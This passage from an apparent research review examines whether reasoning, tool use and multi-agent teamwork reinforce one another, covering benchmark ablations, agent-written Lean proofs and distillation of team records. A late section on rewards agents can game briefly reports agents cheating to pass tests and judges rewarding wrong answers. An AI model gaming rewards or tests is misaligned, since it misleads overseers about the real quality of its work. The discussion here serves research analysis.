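Removing messages hurt coordination most in both models and had a smaller, inconsistent effect on base tasks. Reducing reasoning hurt both coordination and base tasks in both models. Notes seem to have helped Gemini's coordination and made almost no difference to Gemma's.

This may have to do with what the models write. A language model that labelled a sample of the texts found an ordered plan in 68.7% of Gemini's notes and 32.5% of Gemma's. Gemma mostly recorded its position and status, which it would see again in the next observation. Gemini's messages also dealt more often with timing (35.7% against 21.7%), which is crucial when agents have to act in the same step. The labelling model belongs to the Gemini family, which could bias the comparison, but it labelled the function of each text rather than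 its quality.

For Gemini, the three coordination losses are 12.2, 4.4 and 7.8 points. They total 24.4 points, which is more than the full team's score of 17.5%. If the effects were purely additive, a team without messages, notes or full reasoning would score −6.9%, which is impossible. By the formula above, the pairwise interactions plus twice the three-way term must therefore total at least +6.9 points.

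This is only weak evidence of synergy. The confidence interval for Gemini's full score runs from 13.5 to 21.5, and that uncertainty alone moves the bound from about −1 to +15. Gemma's losses add up to 8.5 of its 8.8 points, which is consistent with additive effects. Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale used. Gemini kept 30% of its coordination score without messages, 75% without notes and 55% with less reasoning. If these proportions multiplied, a team with all three restrictions would score about 2%, and there would be no interaction on a multiplicative scale.

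The texts show that reasoning affects the other two components. With reasoning turned down, Gemini's messages shrank from 132 characters to 53 on average and its notes from 207 to 69, and step-by-step plans for coming turns almost disappeared from the notes. Removing reasoning therefore damages messages and notes as well, which may explain part of the 7.8-point loss. Gemma's scores fell without reasoning even though its notes grew from 153 characters to 228 and the share containing words about the future doubled, as if the model were reasoning in its notes instead.

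A separate test of Gemma gives firmer evidence of an interaction. With a full guide to the game but no explanation of joint tasks, the team earned 0.7% of the coordination reward, although its agents could send messages. With the rules for joint tasks and cues about which targets needed them, it earned 8.8%. The earlier test adds a third score, 3.8% with the rules and cues but no messages. Nobody ran the team with neither, but its score can't be below zero, so the interaction between messages and this information is at least

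$$8.8 - 3.8 - 0.7 = +4.3 \text{ points}.$$

The combination also clearly outperforms the better of its two components alone. Messages helped little until the agents knew what to coordinate about, which makes sense. However, the component combined with messaging here is information supplied by the researchers, not reasoning or a tool.

Other team benchmarks have similar gaps. In *AgentWorld* (2026), success rose from 52% to 60% when one agent saw every message and directed the team. The benchmark also includes teams that receive a shared human-written plan but can't talk. Adding teams with both the plan and the messages would let researchers measure whether planning and communication reinforce each other.

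*DPBench* (2026) tests agents that compete for shared resources and can deadlock. Five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90% of runs without memory, 85 to 90% with a memory of recent steps, and 80% with memory and one round of messages. The study suggests that memory may help only when combined with several rounds of messages, which would be synergy, but it didn't test that combination. With 20 runs per version, it could also have missed even a fairly large effect.

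### Teams of different models

Tessera and colleagues also mixed models within a team. They compared each of six mixed teams with the average score of its three models when each played with copies of itself. All six mixed teams did worse on coordination, by 3.3 points on average. Five did better on base tasks, where the mean gain was 1.1 points. Roles made a large difference in one team, made up of Gemini and two Gemma models. It earned 5.0% of the coordination reward with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% when the roles were rotated so that Gemini was the miner. The same models averaged 11.9% in uniform teams.

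Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have trouble aligning their conventions and plans. The comparison would favour uniform teams even without such trouble. Suppose a task succeeds only if all three agents do their part, and that one model does so 90% of the time and the other two each do so 50% of the time. Uniform teams would succeed 72.9%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the time, an average of 32.6%. The mixed team would succeed $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 22.5\%$ of the time, about ten percentage points lower, because a strong model helps most alongside other strong models when every agent has to succeed.

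This differs from debate, where mixed teams were better at overturning wrong majorities. In a debate, one agent with the right answer can be enough to correct the others, whereas ALEM's joint tasks can fail because a single agent is in the wrong place.

### Planning and retrieval in biological data analysis

ALEM's agents had no search engine or interpreter, so the experiment can't show how tool use interacts with the other two abilities. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to combining all three. Single-cell omics measures things like gene activity in individual cells. The benchmark's 50 tasks, such as labelling cell types or merging datasets, require agents to write and run code. For the ablations, Grok3-beta worked either as a single ReAct agent or as a team with separate roles in the framework AutoGen.

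Without the tool for retrieving specialist knowledge, the single agent's success rate fell by 26 percentage points and the team's by 14, so the interaction between retrieval and teamwork is −12 points. Liu and colleagues think agents working together can partly make up for missing knowledge. All the agents ran on the same model, so they could hardly have known different things, but one may have caught another's mistake in using a package. The 12-point difference is six tasks out of 50, so it could also be noise.

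Removing planning lowered the team's performance but raised the single agent's. If that result holds up, planning and teamwork reinforce each other here, whichever scale is used to measure performance. The comparison is uneven, though, because the team lost a separate planner agent, while the single agent lost only some instructions.

In both set-ups, agents needed far more rounds without planning, so planning saved work even where it didn't improve the result. Search similarly saved the Lean agent some calls to the compiler. The extra rounds make the scores harder to compare, because the single agent may have done better without planning partly by making more attempts.

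Good plans also didn't help much if the code was bad. Across the combinations of framework and model, success correlated more strongly and consistently with the quality of the code than with the quality of the plan. The AutoGen team running on DeepSeek-R1 planned about as well as the best models but had a 66% lower success rate. When the prompt listed the main steps of the analysis, plans and code improved but success rates did not. Agents given the longer procedure sometimes made errors in steps they had got right before.

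Removing reflection from the team reduced performance the most, and Liu and colleagues call it the most important module. The version without reflection stopped at the first error in the code. A system that reran failed code with the error message attached, but without an instruction to reflect, might have recovered much of the loss.

Apart from reflection, the components correspond fairly well to the three abilities: retrieval to tool use, planning to reasoning, and teamwork to interaction between agents. The single agent and the team each ran in three versions, one complete, one without retrieval and one without planning. Estimating a three-way interaction term requires eight versions, and the two missing ones are the single agent and the team with both retrieval and planning removed.

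## What do large agent teams with automatic checking show?

Two mathematical projects in 2026 combined strong reasoning, a checking tool and dozens of agents on a far larger scale than any benchmark. Both formalised an existing proof, rewriting it in Lean so that a computer could check every step. Neither project was designed to measure synergy, but both show how a team can work when a program can reliably check whether a contribution is correct.

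### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Anthropic model took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any integer $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents used about six billion output tokens and that their proof is 13 million lines of Lean.

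The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded once the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, had designed with collaborators at Columbia University.

Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each theorem to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent can split a statement into parts, and other agents can search the graph for unproved parts that are ready to work on. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for results to reuse.

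The platform checks each proof using only the statements of the results it depends on, so one agent can derive a theorem from a lemma while another is still proving the lemma. This removes much of the waiting that makes sequential tasks like those in PlanCraft hard to divide among agents.

If a lemma turns out to be false, the work built on it is wasted. Lean rejects faulty proofs, but failed attempts don't show whether the statement is false. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, describes a lemma that one agent approved on the last morning. Another agent then computed a case that the first had only reasoned about and found a counterexample, before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma.

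During the run, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. They offered encouragement and commented on priorities, such as asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The agents had to fill in an enormous amount of detail, but they followed the plan of a published version of Wiles's argument, built on Lean's mathematics library and adapted 106 files from human-led projects.

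### One lemma from assignment to merge

At noon on the tenth day, one agent handed another a statement about "new vectors", which the proof needed to connect certain symmetries with modular forms. It was labelled as weeks of work. The second agent showed that the statement would follow from a more abstract theorem, and it had already worked out most of the difficult mathematics in a proof it wrote the previous Friday.

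Prove2Me accepted the agent's 7,300 lines of Lean on the first try at 2:16 pm. The original statement then counted as proved, and a third agent's statement that depended on it counted as proved four minutes later.

Prove2Me checks proofs one at a time, so the combined proof could still have failed after the run, for instance if two statements each relied on the other. The morning after the last statement was proved, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and the next day it built them as a single Lean project. That build fails if any proof has a gap or uses an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and confirmed with a separate program that the proof is valid.

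Most lemmas probably went less smoothly. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, and some of them describe rejections. On the ninth day, Lean rejected a file with puzzling "Ambiguous term" errors, which the agent traced to two things in the library that were both called Gamma.

### What a rejection costs

Suppose an attempt at a lemma succeeds with probability $p$, and an attempt plus its check costs $c$. With a perfect checker, agents can keep trying until a proof passes, at an expected cost of $c/p$. If 20% of attempts succeed, a lemma takes five attempts on average, so the project costs five times as much as it would if every attempt succeeded. Without a checker, even small error rates add up over a large project. If agents got each of the 29,511 theorems right 99.99% of the time, the complete proof would have only about a 5% chance of being free of errors.

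The checker has to be extremely reliable for this to work. If it accepts every correct proof but also accepts a wrong one with probability $f$, the share of accepted lemmas that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

With $p$ at 20% and $f$ at 1%, that share is 3.8%, or more than 1,100 of the 29,511 theorems. An AI reviewer that missed only one wrong proof in a hundred would be useful for many purposes, but no one could trust a proof of this size that relied on it.

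A checker also makes it easier to combine the agents' work. One correct proof is enough however many other agents fail, whereas a vote works only if the right answer is the most common one. Once Lean has accepted a proof, other agents need only the theorem's statement, so the agent that used the new-vector result didn't have to read its 7,300 lines. Ordinary summaries between agents can lose details and spread errors, but a theorem's statement includes everything another proof needs.

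Lean doesn't check whether the work is efficient or readable. In an assessment Anthropic published, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Agents working in isolation had evidently proved the same results many times.

### Finite simple groups in 24 days

A finite group describes a finite set of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists them all. Its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents a complete Lean proof of the theorem, about 43.1 million lines long. The company's engineers and mathematicians produced it in 24 days by directing dozens of agents.

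Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents began with a blueprint of 108 milestones based on 139 papers and books. According to 虎嗅网's news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the work consisted of about 380 smaller tasks. A shared map of the proof shows which parts agents are working on and which ones Lean has just verified. People seem to have been more closely involved than in the Fermat project. The site credits 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics.

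Checking every line also exposed errors in the published proof. 虎嗅网 counts 34 major logical flaws. The most serious was in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a claim fails for one group, PSL₂(49). Repeated attempts to prove a step like this can't succeed, because the claim is false. Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon on a new theorem that closes the gap, building on ideas Solomon published in 1976.

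The classification also depends more on people checking what the theorem says. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers, so a badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof can't weaken the result. The statement of the classification theorem refers to several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions. If someone defined one of those families too broadly, Lean would accept a weaker theorem without reporting an error.

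### A second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Martin describes a later run in which agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem again, without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | A lead agent, a database and Git |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
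| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The lead agent was told to split the problem into parts and assign them to 999 helpers. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Each agent worked on its own branch in Git, a system that tracks changes to code. When it finished a proof, it asked to merge it into a shared main branch, where a grader checked it.

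This is close to an ablation of Prove2Me and the researcher, but too much else changed. The second team had a newer model, a list of 60 statements outlining the proof, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The result shows that agents running a newer model can coordinate through general-purpose tools when they have a good outline, but not that Prove2Me was unnecessary in August, when agents without it had failed.

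Neither run was compared with a single agent, because one agent would have taken too long. The 1,000 agents wrote about two million tokens each on average, and at the same pace, one agent would need more than three years to write as many as the whole team. The team therefore clearly saved time. A single agent might have needed fewer tokens, since it wouldn't have to coordinate, or more, since it would have to condense its context repeatedly.

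### When the checker gives a score

In many problems, the only goal is to improve a score. In *SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs for such problems, including packing circles and scheduling database transactions, and an automatic evaluator scores each program. The work started from the observation that a long-running coding agent tends to settle on one approach and then spend hours on small edits.

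In SwarmResearch, an orchestrator receives a summary and score for every attempt. It chooses whether each new subagent starts from the original program or any earlier solution. Most subagents begin with a fresh context. Each works on its own Git branch, so other subagents can still extend a solution that isn't yet the best.

The main test covered 15 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. SwarmResearch had $50 per task, as did CORAL, a system in which four agents share a memory. SwarmResearch did better than CORAL on ten tasks, equally well on two and worse on three. EvoX, which evolves programs without an orchestrator, cost $23.50 per task on average. Virk and colleagues report that SwarmResearch beat EvoX on 13 tasks, but their scores show 12 wins, one tie and two losses.

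These results are encouraging but fairly rough. Each system ran only once per task, and some winning margins are tiny, such as 2.635996 against 2.635985 on circle packing. On five programming-contest problems, SwarmResearch earned ratings between 1,304 and 2,543, while the best human ratings were around 3,500. CORAL is also a team, so the comparison with it is between two ways of organising agents.

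A smaller experiment isolates the effect of choosing which solutions to extend. The orchestrator, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could only pick each subagent's starting solution, not suggest ideas. The subagents used the weaker Minimax-M2.5 and made up to 60 attempts in total. The alternative divided 60 attempts among a fixed number of agents and rounds, and the table shows the best of five such arrangements. Scores are averages over three runs.

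| Task | Best fixed arrangement | Orchestrator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Signal processing (higher is better) | 0.637 | 0.679 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.244 | 2.294 |
| Transaction scheduling (higher is better) | 3,775 | 4,049 |
| Cloudcast (lower is better) | 714.3 | 672.3 |
| Autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.4649 | 1.4652 |

The orchestrator beat the best of five fixed arrangements on four of the five tasks and added only 7.7% to the output tokens. The best arrangement was picked after the results were known, which favours the fixed arrangements, so this is reasonable evidence that choosing well matters. It doesn't show that the choice requires a language model, because a simple rule, such as always extending the three best solutions, might have done as well. The experiment also doesn't show how a single agent would have done with 60 attempts, because the fixed arrangements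 had between 5 and 30 agents.

One case study compares CORAL and SwarmResearch with a single agent given about the same amount of time. The task was to speed up speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts tokens and a large language model checks them. All three systems used Claude Opus 4.8. After about 12 hours, the single agent's program ran 1.80 times as fast as ordinary decoding, CORAL's 2.26 times and SwarmResearch's 4.58 times.

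The most useful change was batching, a standard technique that processes several questions together. Of the three solutions, only SwarmResearch's used it. One of its subagents tried batching on a fresh branch after others had spent a long time on different approaches, which fits the idea that fresh contexts keep a team from settling on one approach too early.

But SwarmResearch's program also answered fewer test questions correctly than the single agent's, 60.6% against 65.8%. SwarmResearch had an analysis of the starting program from an earlier run, and its agents, working at once, probably used more tokens than the single agent. With a single run on one task, the comparison can't separate the benefit of teamwork from these differences.

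The case study also shows a risk of using a noisy checker. One subagent changed how the program accepts drafted tokens, measured an improvement and explained why the change worked. Virk and colleagues then ran tests with more random seeds and found no support for the explanation. Lean would have rejected a proof with an unsupported step, but with a noisy checker a bad idea can score well by luck and end up in a solution that later agents extend.

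### Comparisons with something removed

The clearest measurement of parallel work in formalisation comes from FormaTheoria, a project at Tsinghua University that proved four theorems on the way to the classification. It ran independent tasks in parallel, worked out shared prerequisites once, and made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel runs, according to 韩 (2026) in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. The figure doesn't show whether the parallel runs proved anything that a single sequence of runs could not.

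Dependencies within a proof also limit how much extra agents can speed it up. The network behind one of the theorems has 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependencies is 458 steps. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the ones it depends on, even unlimited agents could finish only about 66 times as fast as one. Fixing the statements in advance, as Prove2Me allows, can avoid this limit.

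Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares how coordinated and independent agents search for security flaws in open-source software. The 45 coordinated agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its findings were in code outside the areas the independent agents had to search. Within those areas, the two methods seemed comparable, so the team's freedom to choose where to look may explain much of its lead. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so using both was worthwhile.

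In this task, one agent's mistake doesn't undermine another's finding. Anthropic also gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game, where the parts do depend on each other and no automatic check can measure the game's quality. Every game was poor. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of code changes that agents merged fell steeply as teams grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because they kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged a high share of their changes. A game differs from a proof in other ways too, so the lack of an automatic check may not be the only reason for the poor results.

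Researchers could afford a proper test of synergy on a smaller theorem. Anthropic reports that agents on three consumer subscriptions formalised Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. On a project of that size, researchers could give a team and a single agent the same number of tokens, run each with and without Lean's feedback, and use Lean to grade all four results. That would show whether the feedback helps a team more than it helps a single agent.

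## Can progress in one ability be used to train the others?

Abilities could also reinforce one another over time if the records of what agents do become training data for the next model. Plaat and colleagues describe this as a virtuous cycle in which better reasoning lets agents act more competently, competent agents can take part in teams and simulated societies, and the records of this activity help train a model that reasons better. They see the cycle partly as an answer to the shortage of new text to train on.

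For the cycle to keep turning, several things have to be true:

- The records contain something better than the model would write on its own.
- People or programs can pick out the good records.
- A model trained on them does better without the team.
- The gain reaches other abilities, not just the one that produced the records.
- The improved model produces records good enough for another round.

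Plaat and colleagues make the selection of records an explicit condition, but they offer the cycle as a whole without testing its parts.

In principle, one model can do everything a team does. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) points out that if every agent is a program and the rules for exchanging messages are fixed, a single program can simulate the whole team with only moderate overhead. But that program still does all of the team's computation. A model trained to replace a team usually writes far less text than the team, so it has to learn shortcuts.

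Merging a team of agents into one doesn't always involve training, either. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turns each agent's role into a skill (a description, instructions and sometimes a tool) and lets one agent choose among the skills. This changes the agent's prompt but not the model.

### A search team's records in one model

In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) distilled the open-source multi-agent system OAgents into Qwen2.5 models, which means they trained the models on its output. They rewrote each OAgents run as one continuous text, with labels marking the plan, thinking, tool calls and reflection. The trained model writes all of these parts in a single context, so it is one agent by Anthropic's criterion, although the paper describes it as several.

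For the web-search version, they dropped runs that had fewer than five steps or a wrong answer. They also kept fewer of the runs that lacked reflection and gave extra weight to runs that recovered from an early mistake. They trained the model to imitate the remaining 7,607 runs, then used reinforcement learning on 10,427 other questions that a 72B model could rarely answer without tools.

| | GAIA | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
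|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B without tools | 6.8 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| After imitating the team's runs | 50.5 | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 55.3 | 11.1 | 18.0 |
| Original team, running on GPT-4.1 | 58.3 | 13.7 | 20.2 |

The trained model came within about three points of the team on each benchmark. On ten GAIA questions, it used an average of 24,047 tokens, compared with 156,400 for the team.

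Much of the improvement over the untrained model comes from having tools. Search-o1, which lets the same model search without further training, scores 28.2 on GAIA. The team ran on a different model, so the remaining gap doesn't show how the trained model would compare with a team of Qwen models.

A more useful comparison is with ReAct agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model. After imitation alone, three of these agents scored between 35.0 and 46.6 on GAIA, while the model that had imitated the team scored 50.5. After all training, the best ReAct agent scored 53.2 and the model that had imitated the team scored 55.3, a difference of about two of the 103 questions. The agents had also trained on different questions. The team's records may have been better training material, but the evidence is weak.

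Training on these records mainly taught the model how to search. Li, Lin and colleagues deliberately excluded the text returned by tools from what the model learned to predict, though the model could still pick up facts that the agents repeated in their own reasoning. Plaat and colleagues, by contrast, value agents' contact with the world because it yields new empirical data.

Distillation can also happen before the end of training. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* proposes adding agent data to a further round of pre-training, on the grounds that teaching a model every agent skill afterwards creates conflicts like those from training reasoning and tool use together.

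### Learning from debates

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, distilled debates among five copies of a model, without tools. They tried three methods. In the simplest, the student model imitates reasoning that led to a correct answer. Another gives it several different solutions to each problem. The most elaborate trains a separate model to score individual steps by how well they fit the debate's conclusion, then uses those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. These are scores on GSM8K after training on GSM8K problems:

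| Student | Debaters | Before | Imitation | Several solutions | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 88.17 | 87.11 | 86.43 | 88.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 88.17 | 86.73 | 87.11 | 89.05 |
| Gemma-7B | Qwen3-32B | 51.10 | 63.23 | 66.26 | 63.07 |

The most important case for the cycle is Qwen3-8B learning from debates among copies of itself, because a frontier model has no stronger model to learn from. Two of the methods lowered its score, while step rewards raised it by 0.25 points, or about three problems.

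Gemma's large gains probably came more from the stronger debaters than from the debate. Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on records of Qwen3-32B copies voting without discussion. This raised its GSM8K score by less than half a point, compared with 0.88 points for the best result from training on debates. The study has no error bars, so even that small advantage for debate is uncertain.

The written reasoning did matter. When Qwen3-8B trained on the correct answers to GSM8K problems without any reasoning, its score fell to 81.35.

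*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of whether a model can learn from its own debates. Three copies of a model debated 500 problems over two rounds, and the model then trained on the responses that agreed with the final majority, without a stronger teacher or an answer key. Subramaniam and colleagues tested the trained model alone and in new debates with copies of itself, which gives all four scores needed to calculate an interaction. The table averages their results for arithmetic, GSM8K and competition mathematics.

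| | Alone | Alone, trained | Debate | Debate, trained | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 79.1 | 79.8 | −1.5 |
| Phi-3 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 | 80.3 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.0 | 28.7 | 30.1 | 31.8 | −6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 58.1 | 59.5 | 61.6 | −1.0 |

Training raised the solo score by an average of 4.2 points, a little over half of the 7.7 points that debate added to the untrained model, so a single model can learn some of the benefit of a debate. Debate added less after training in all four models, as one would expect if training had taught them part of what they used to gain from debating, though only Mistral's drop is clearly larger than the margin of error. Debate still added about five points to the trained models.

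However, models may improve more by training on their own solutions after checking them against the correct answers, as in STaR, than by training on debates. Working alone, GPT-3.5 averaged 78.3 after STaR and 70.4 after training on debates. For Phi-3 the scores were 77.5 and 75.3, and only Mistral did better with debates (28.7, against 26.9). The comparison is uneven because STaR also ran for several rounds.

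### From solo training to teamwork

There is less evidence that training a model alone makes it a better teammate. Subramaniam and colleagues trained models on answers that their copies had given without discussion, and this raised the accuracy of a later vote by an average of 2.3 points. But voting doesn't require the models to cooperate, only to answer correctly more often.

Kim, Lai and colleagues found that a small model developed conversational habits, such as questioning its own reasoning, while training by itself on number puzzles. This might be good practice for questioning other agents' reasoning, but their result concerns conversation within one model's text. Results from the survival game ALEM are less encouraging, since GPT-5.4's agents were among the best at ordinary tasks but earned little of the reward for coordination.

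Skills also transfer unevenly between tools. Li, Lin and colleagues trained one model on code and mathematics, with Python as its only tool. When the prompt described a web search tool and an image inspector, the model called both correctly on the first attempt. A model trained only on web search mostly failed to format its Python calls correctly. The researchers attribute the difference to the strict formatting that the code model had practised. This explanation is plausible, but they describe individual cases and give no success rates.

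To test transfer directly, researchers could train one copy of a model alone and another in a team, with the same problems and the same amount of computation, and then test both copies alone and in teams. The test teams should include unfamiliar partners, since agents that train together may rely on habits that only they share.

### One transfer or a continuing cycle

*Chain-of-Agents* and *AgentArk* both describe a single transfer, in which a model learns from the records of an existing team. The model then learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, but it never joins a new team whose records train a successor.

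Subramaniam and colleagues repeated a cycle of debate and training for five rounds. Three models learned to write first answers, and three others learned to criticise and revise them. Each model was trained only on its own contributions, and the trained models then debated again to produce the next round's data. On competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 58.8% after one round to 66.0% after five with Phi-3, and from 22.5% to 28.2% with Mistral.

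Those are scores for the whole team. When they trained a single model repeatedly on debate records, its performance peaked after one round and then fell. The five-round result also covers only one benchmark and two small models, and each round reused the same 500 training problems. This result shows that a team can keep improving for a while, but completing the cycle that Plaat and colleagues describe would require distilling the six specialised models into one and starting again. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest such a distillation as a way to cut costs.

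Loss of diversity probably explains much of the single model's decline. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives the right one with probability $p$, and three copies vote. The vote is right with probability

$$p' = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

If the next model learns to answer correctly with probability $p'$, a question that starts at 60% reaches 97% after five rounds, while one that starts at 40% falls to 3%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy stays at 50% throughout. The copies end up agreeing on almost everything, including their wrong answers, so further votes and debates rarely correct a mistake.

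Consistent with this, the single model's responses became much more alike over the rounds, while those of the separately trained models stayed diverse. Neither sampling more randomly from the single model nor giving the agents different identifiers in their prompts made up the difference. With Llama 3, the version with identifiers scored 50.8%, compared with 57.4% for separately trained models and 51.6% for an ordinary debate. Roles may be able to share parameters when the environment supplies a reward, as in the search team trained by *UnityMAS-O*, but sharing seems riskier when the agents' agreement is the only training signal.

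### Errors in the records

A majority vote can also put wrong answers into the training data. Before training, Phi-3 agents got 53.4% of the competition problems right through debate, and Mistral agents got 18.2%. If the training problems were about as hard, nearly half of Phi-3's labels and more than four-fifths of Mistral's were wrong. The models still improved slightly, perhaps because more agents agree on right answers, so those answers make up more of the training examples.

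Checking training records against an answer key removes those with wrong final answers, but not those with errors in earlier steps. Luo and colleagues and Li, Lin and colleagues both favoured records in which an agent makes a mistake and then corrects it. Such records can teach a model to recover from mistakes, but a model that imitates the whole record also learns to write the mistake. Training only on the correction, with the mistake left in the context, would avoid this.

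It is also hard to tell from a team's record which contributions deserve credit. If a team succeeds despite bad advice, training that rewards the whole run will reinforce the advice too. Qi and colleagues note that an error can pass through so many exchanges that its origin is lost, and that even a correct diagnosis rarely leads to a lasting improvement in the team. Of the 84 works in Chenchen Zhang's survey, only two attach a training signal to individual messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened without the message.

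### Rewards that agents can game

In *Chain-of-Agents*, a language model set the web agent's reward by judging whether its answers were correct. The reward was all-or-nothing, which Li, Lin and colleagues argue makes gaming less likely. This prevents the agent from collecting partial credit for good formatting, but it still receives the full reward for a wrong answer that the judge marks correct. Because a language model also graded the final tests, such answers could raise the test score too.

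Cheating would be harder to contain in a training loop than in the teams Vaid studied. In those teams, copying mostly stopped when a fresh agent took over with only a predecessor's notes. If developers trained the next model on every run that passed the tests, its training examples would include runs that passed by cheating, and starting with an empty context would not remove what the model learned from them.

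### Work that nobody can check reliably

The need to check answers also limits which abilities the cycle can improve. Li, Lin and colleagues left out mathematical problems that require a proof, because they had no automatic way to grade one. For part of their mathematics data, they also dropped questions that another model had failed in all 16 attempts. Both choices are sensible for efficient training, but they favour problems with short answers that existing models can sometimes solve. Proof checkers such as Lean could allow training to include proof problems.

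An agent can learn little from some records, even when their results can be checked. Luo and colleagues found the smallest gains on medical questions, which depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

The part of the cycle that relies on simulated societies is the hardest to defend. An experimenter can record how a thousand agents negotiate or form social norms, but has no reference answers for judging whether they did it well or whether people would behave that way. Training on such records could strengthen the model's existing habits. Games like ALEM are a more promising source of data on cooperation because the program can check whether three agents acted on the same target in the same step.
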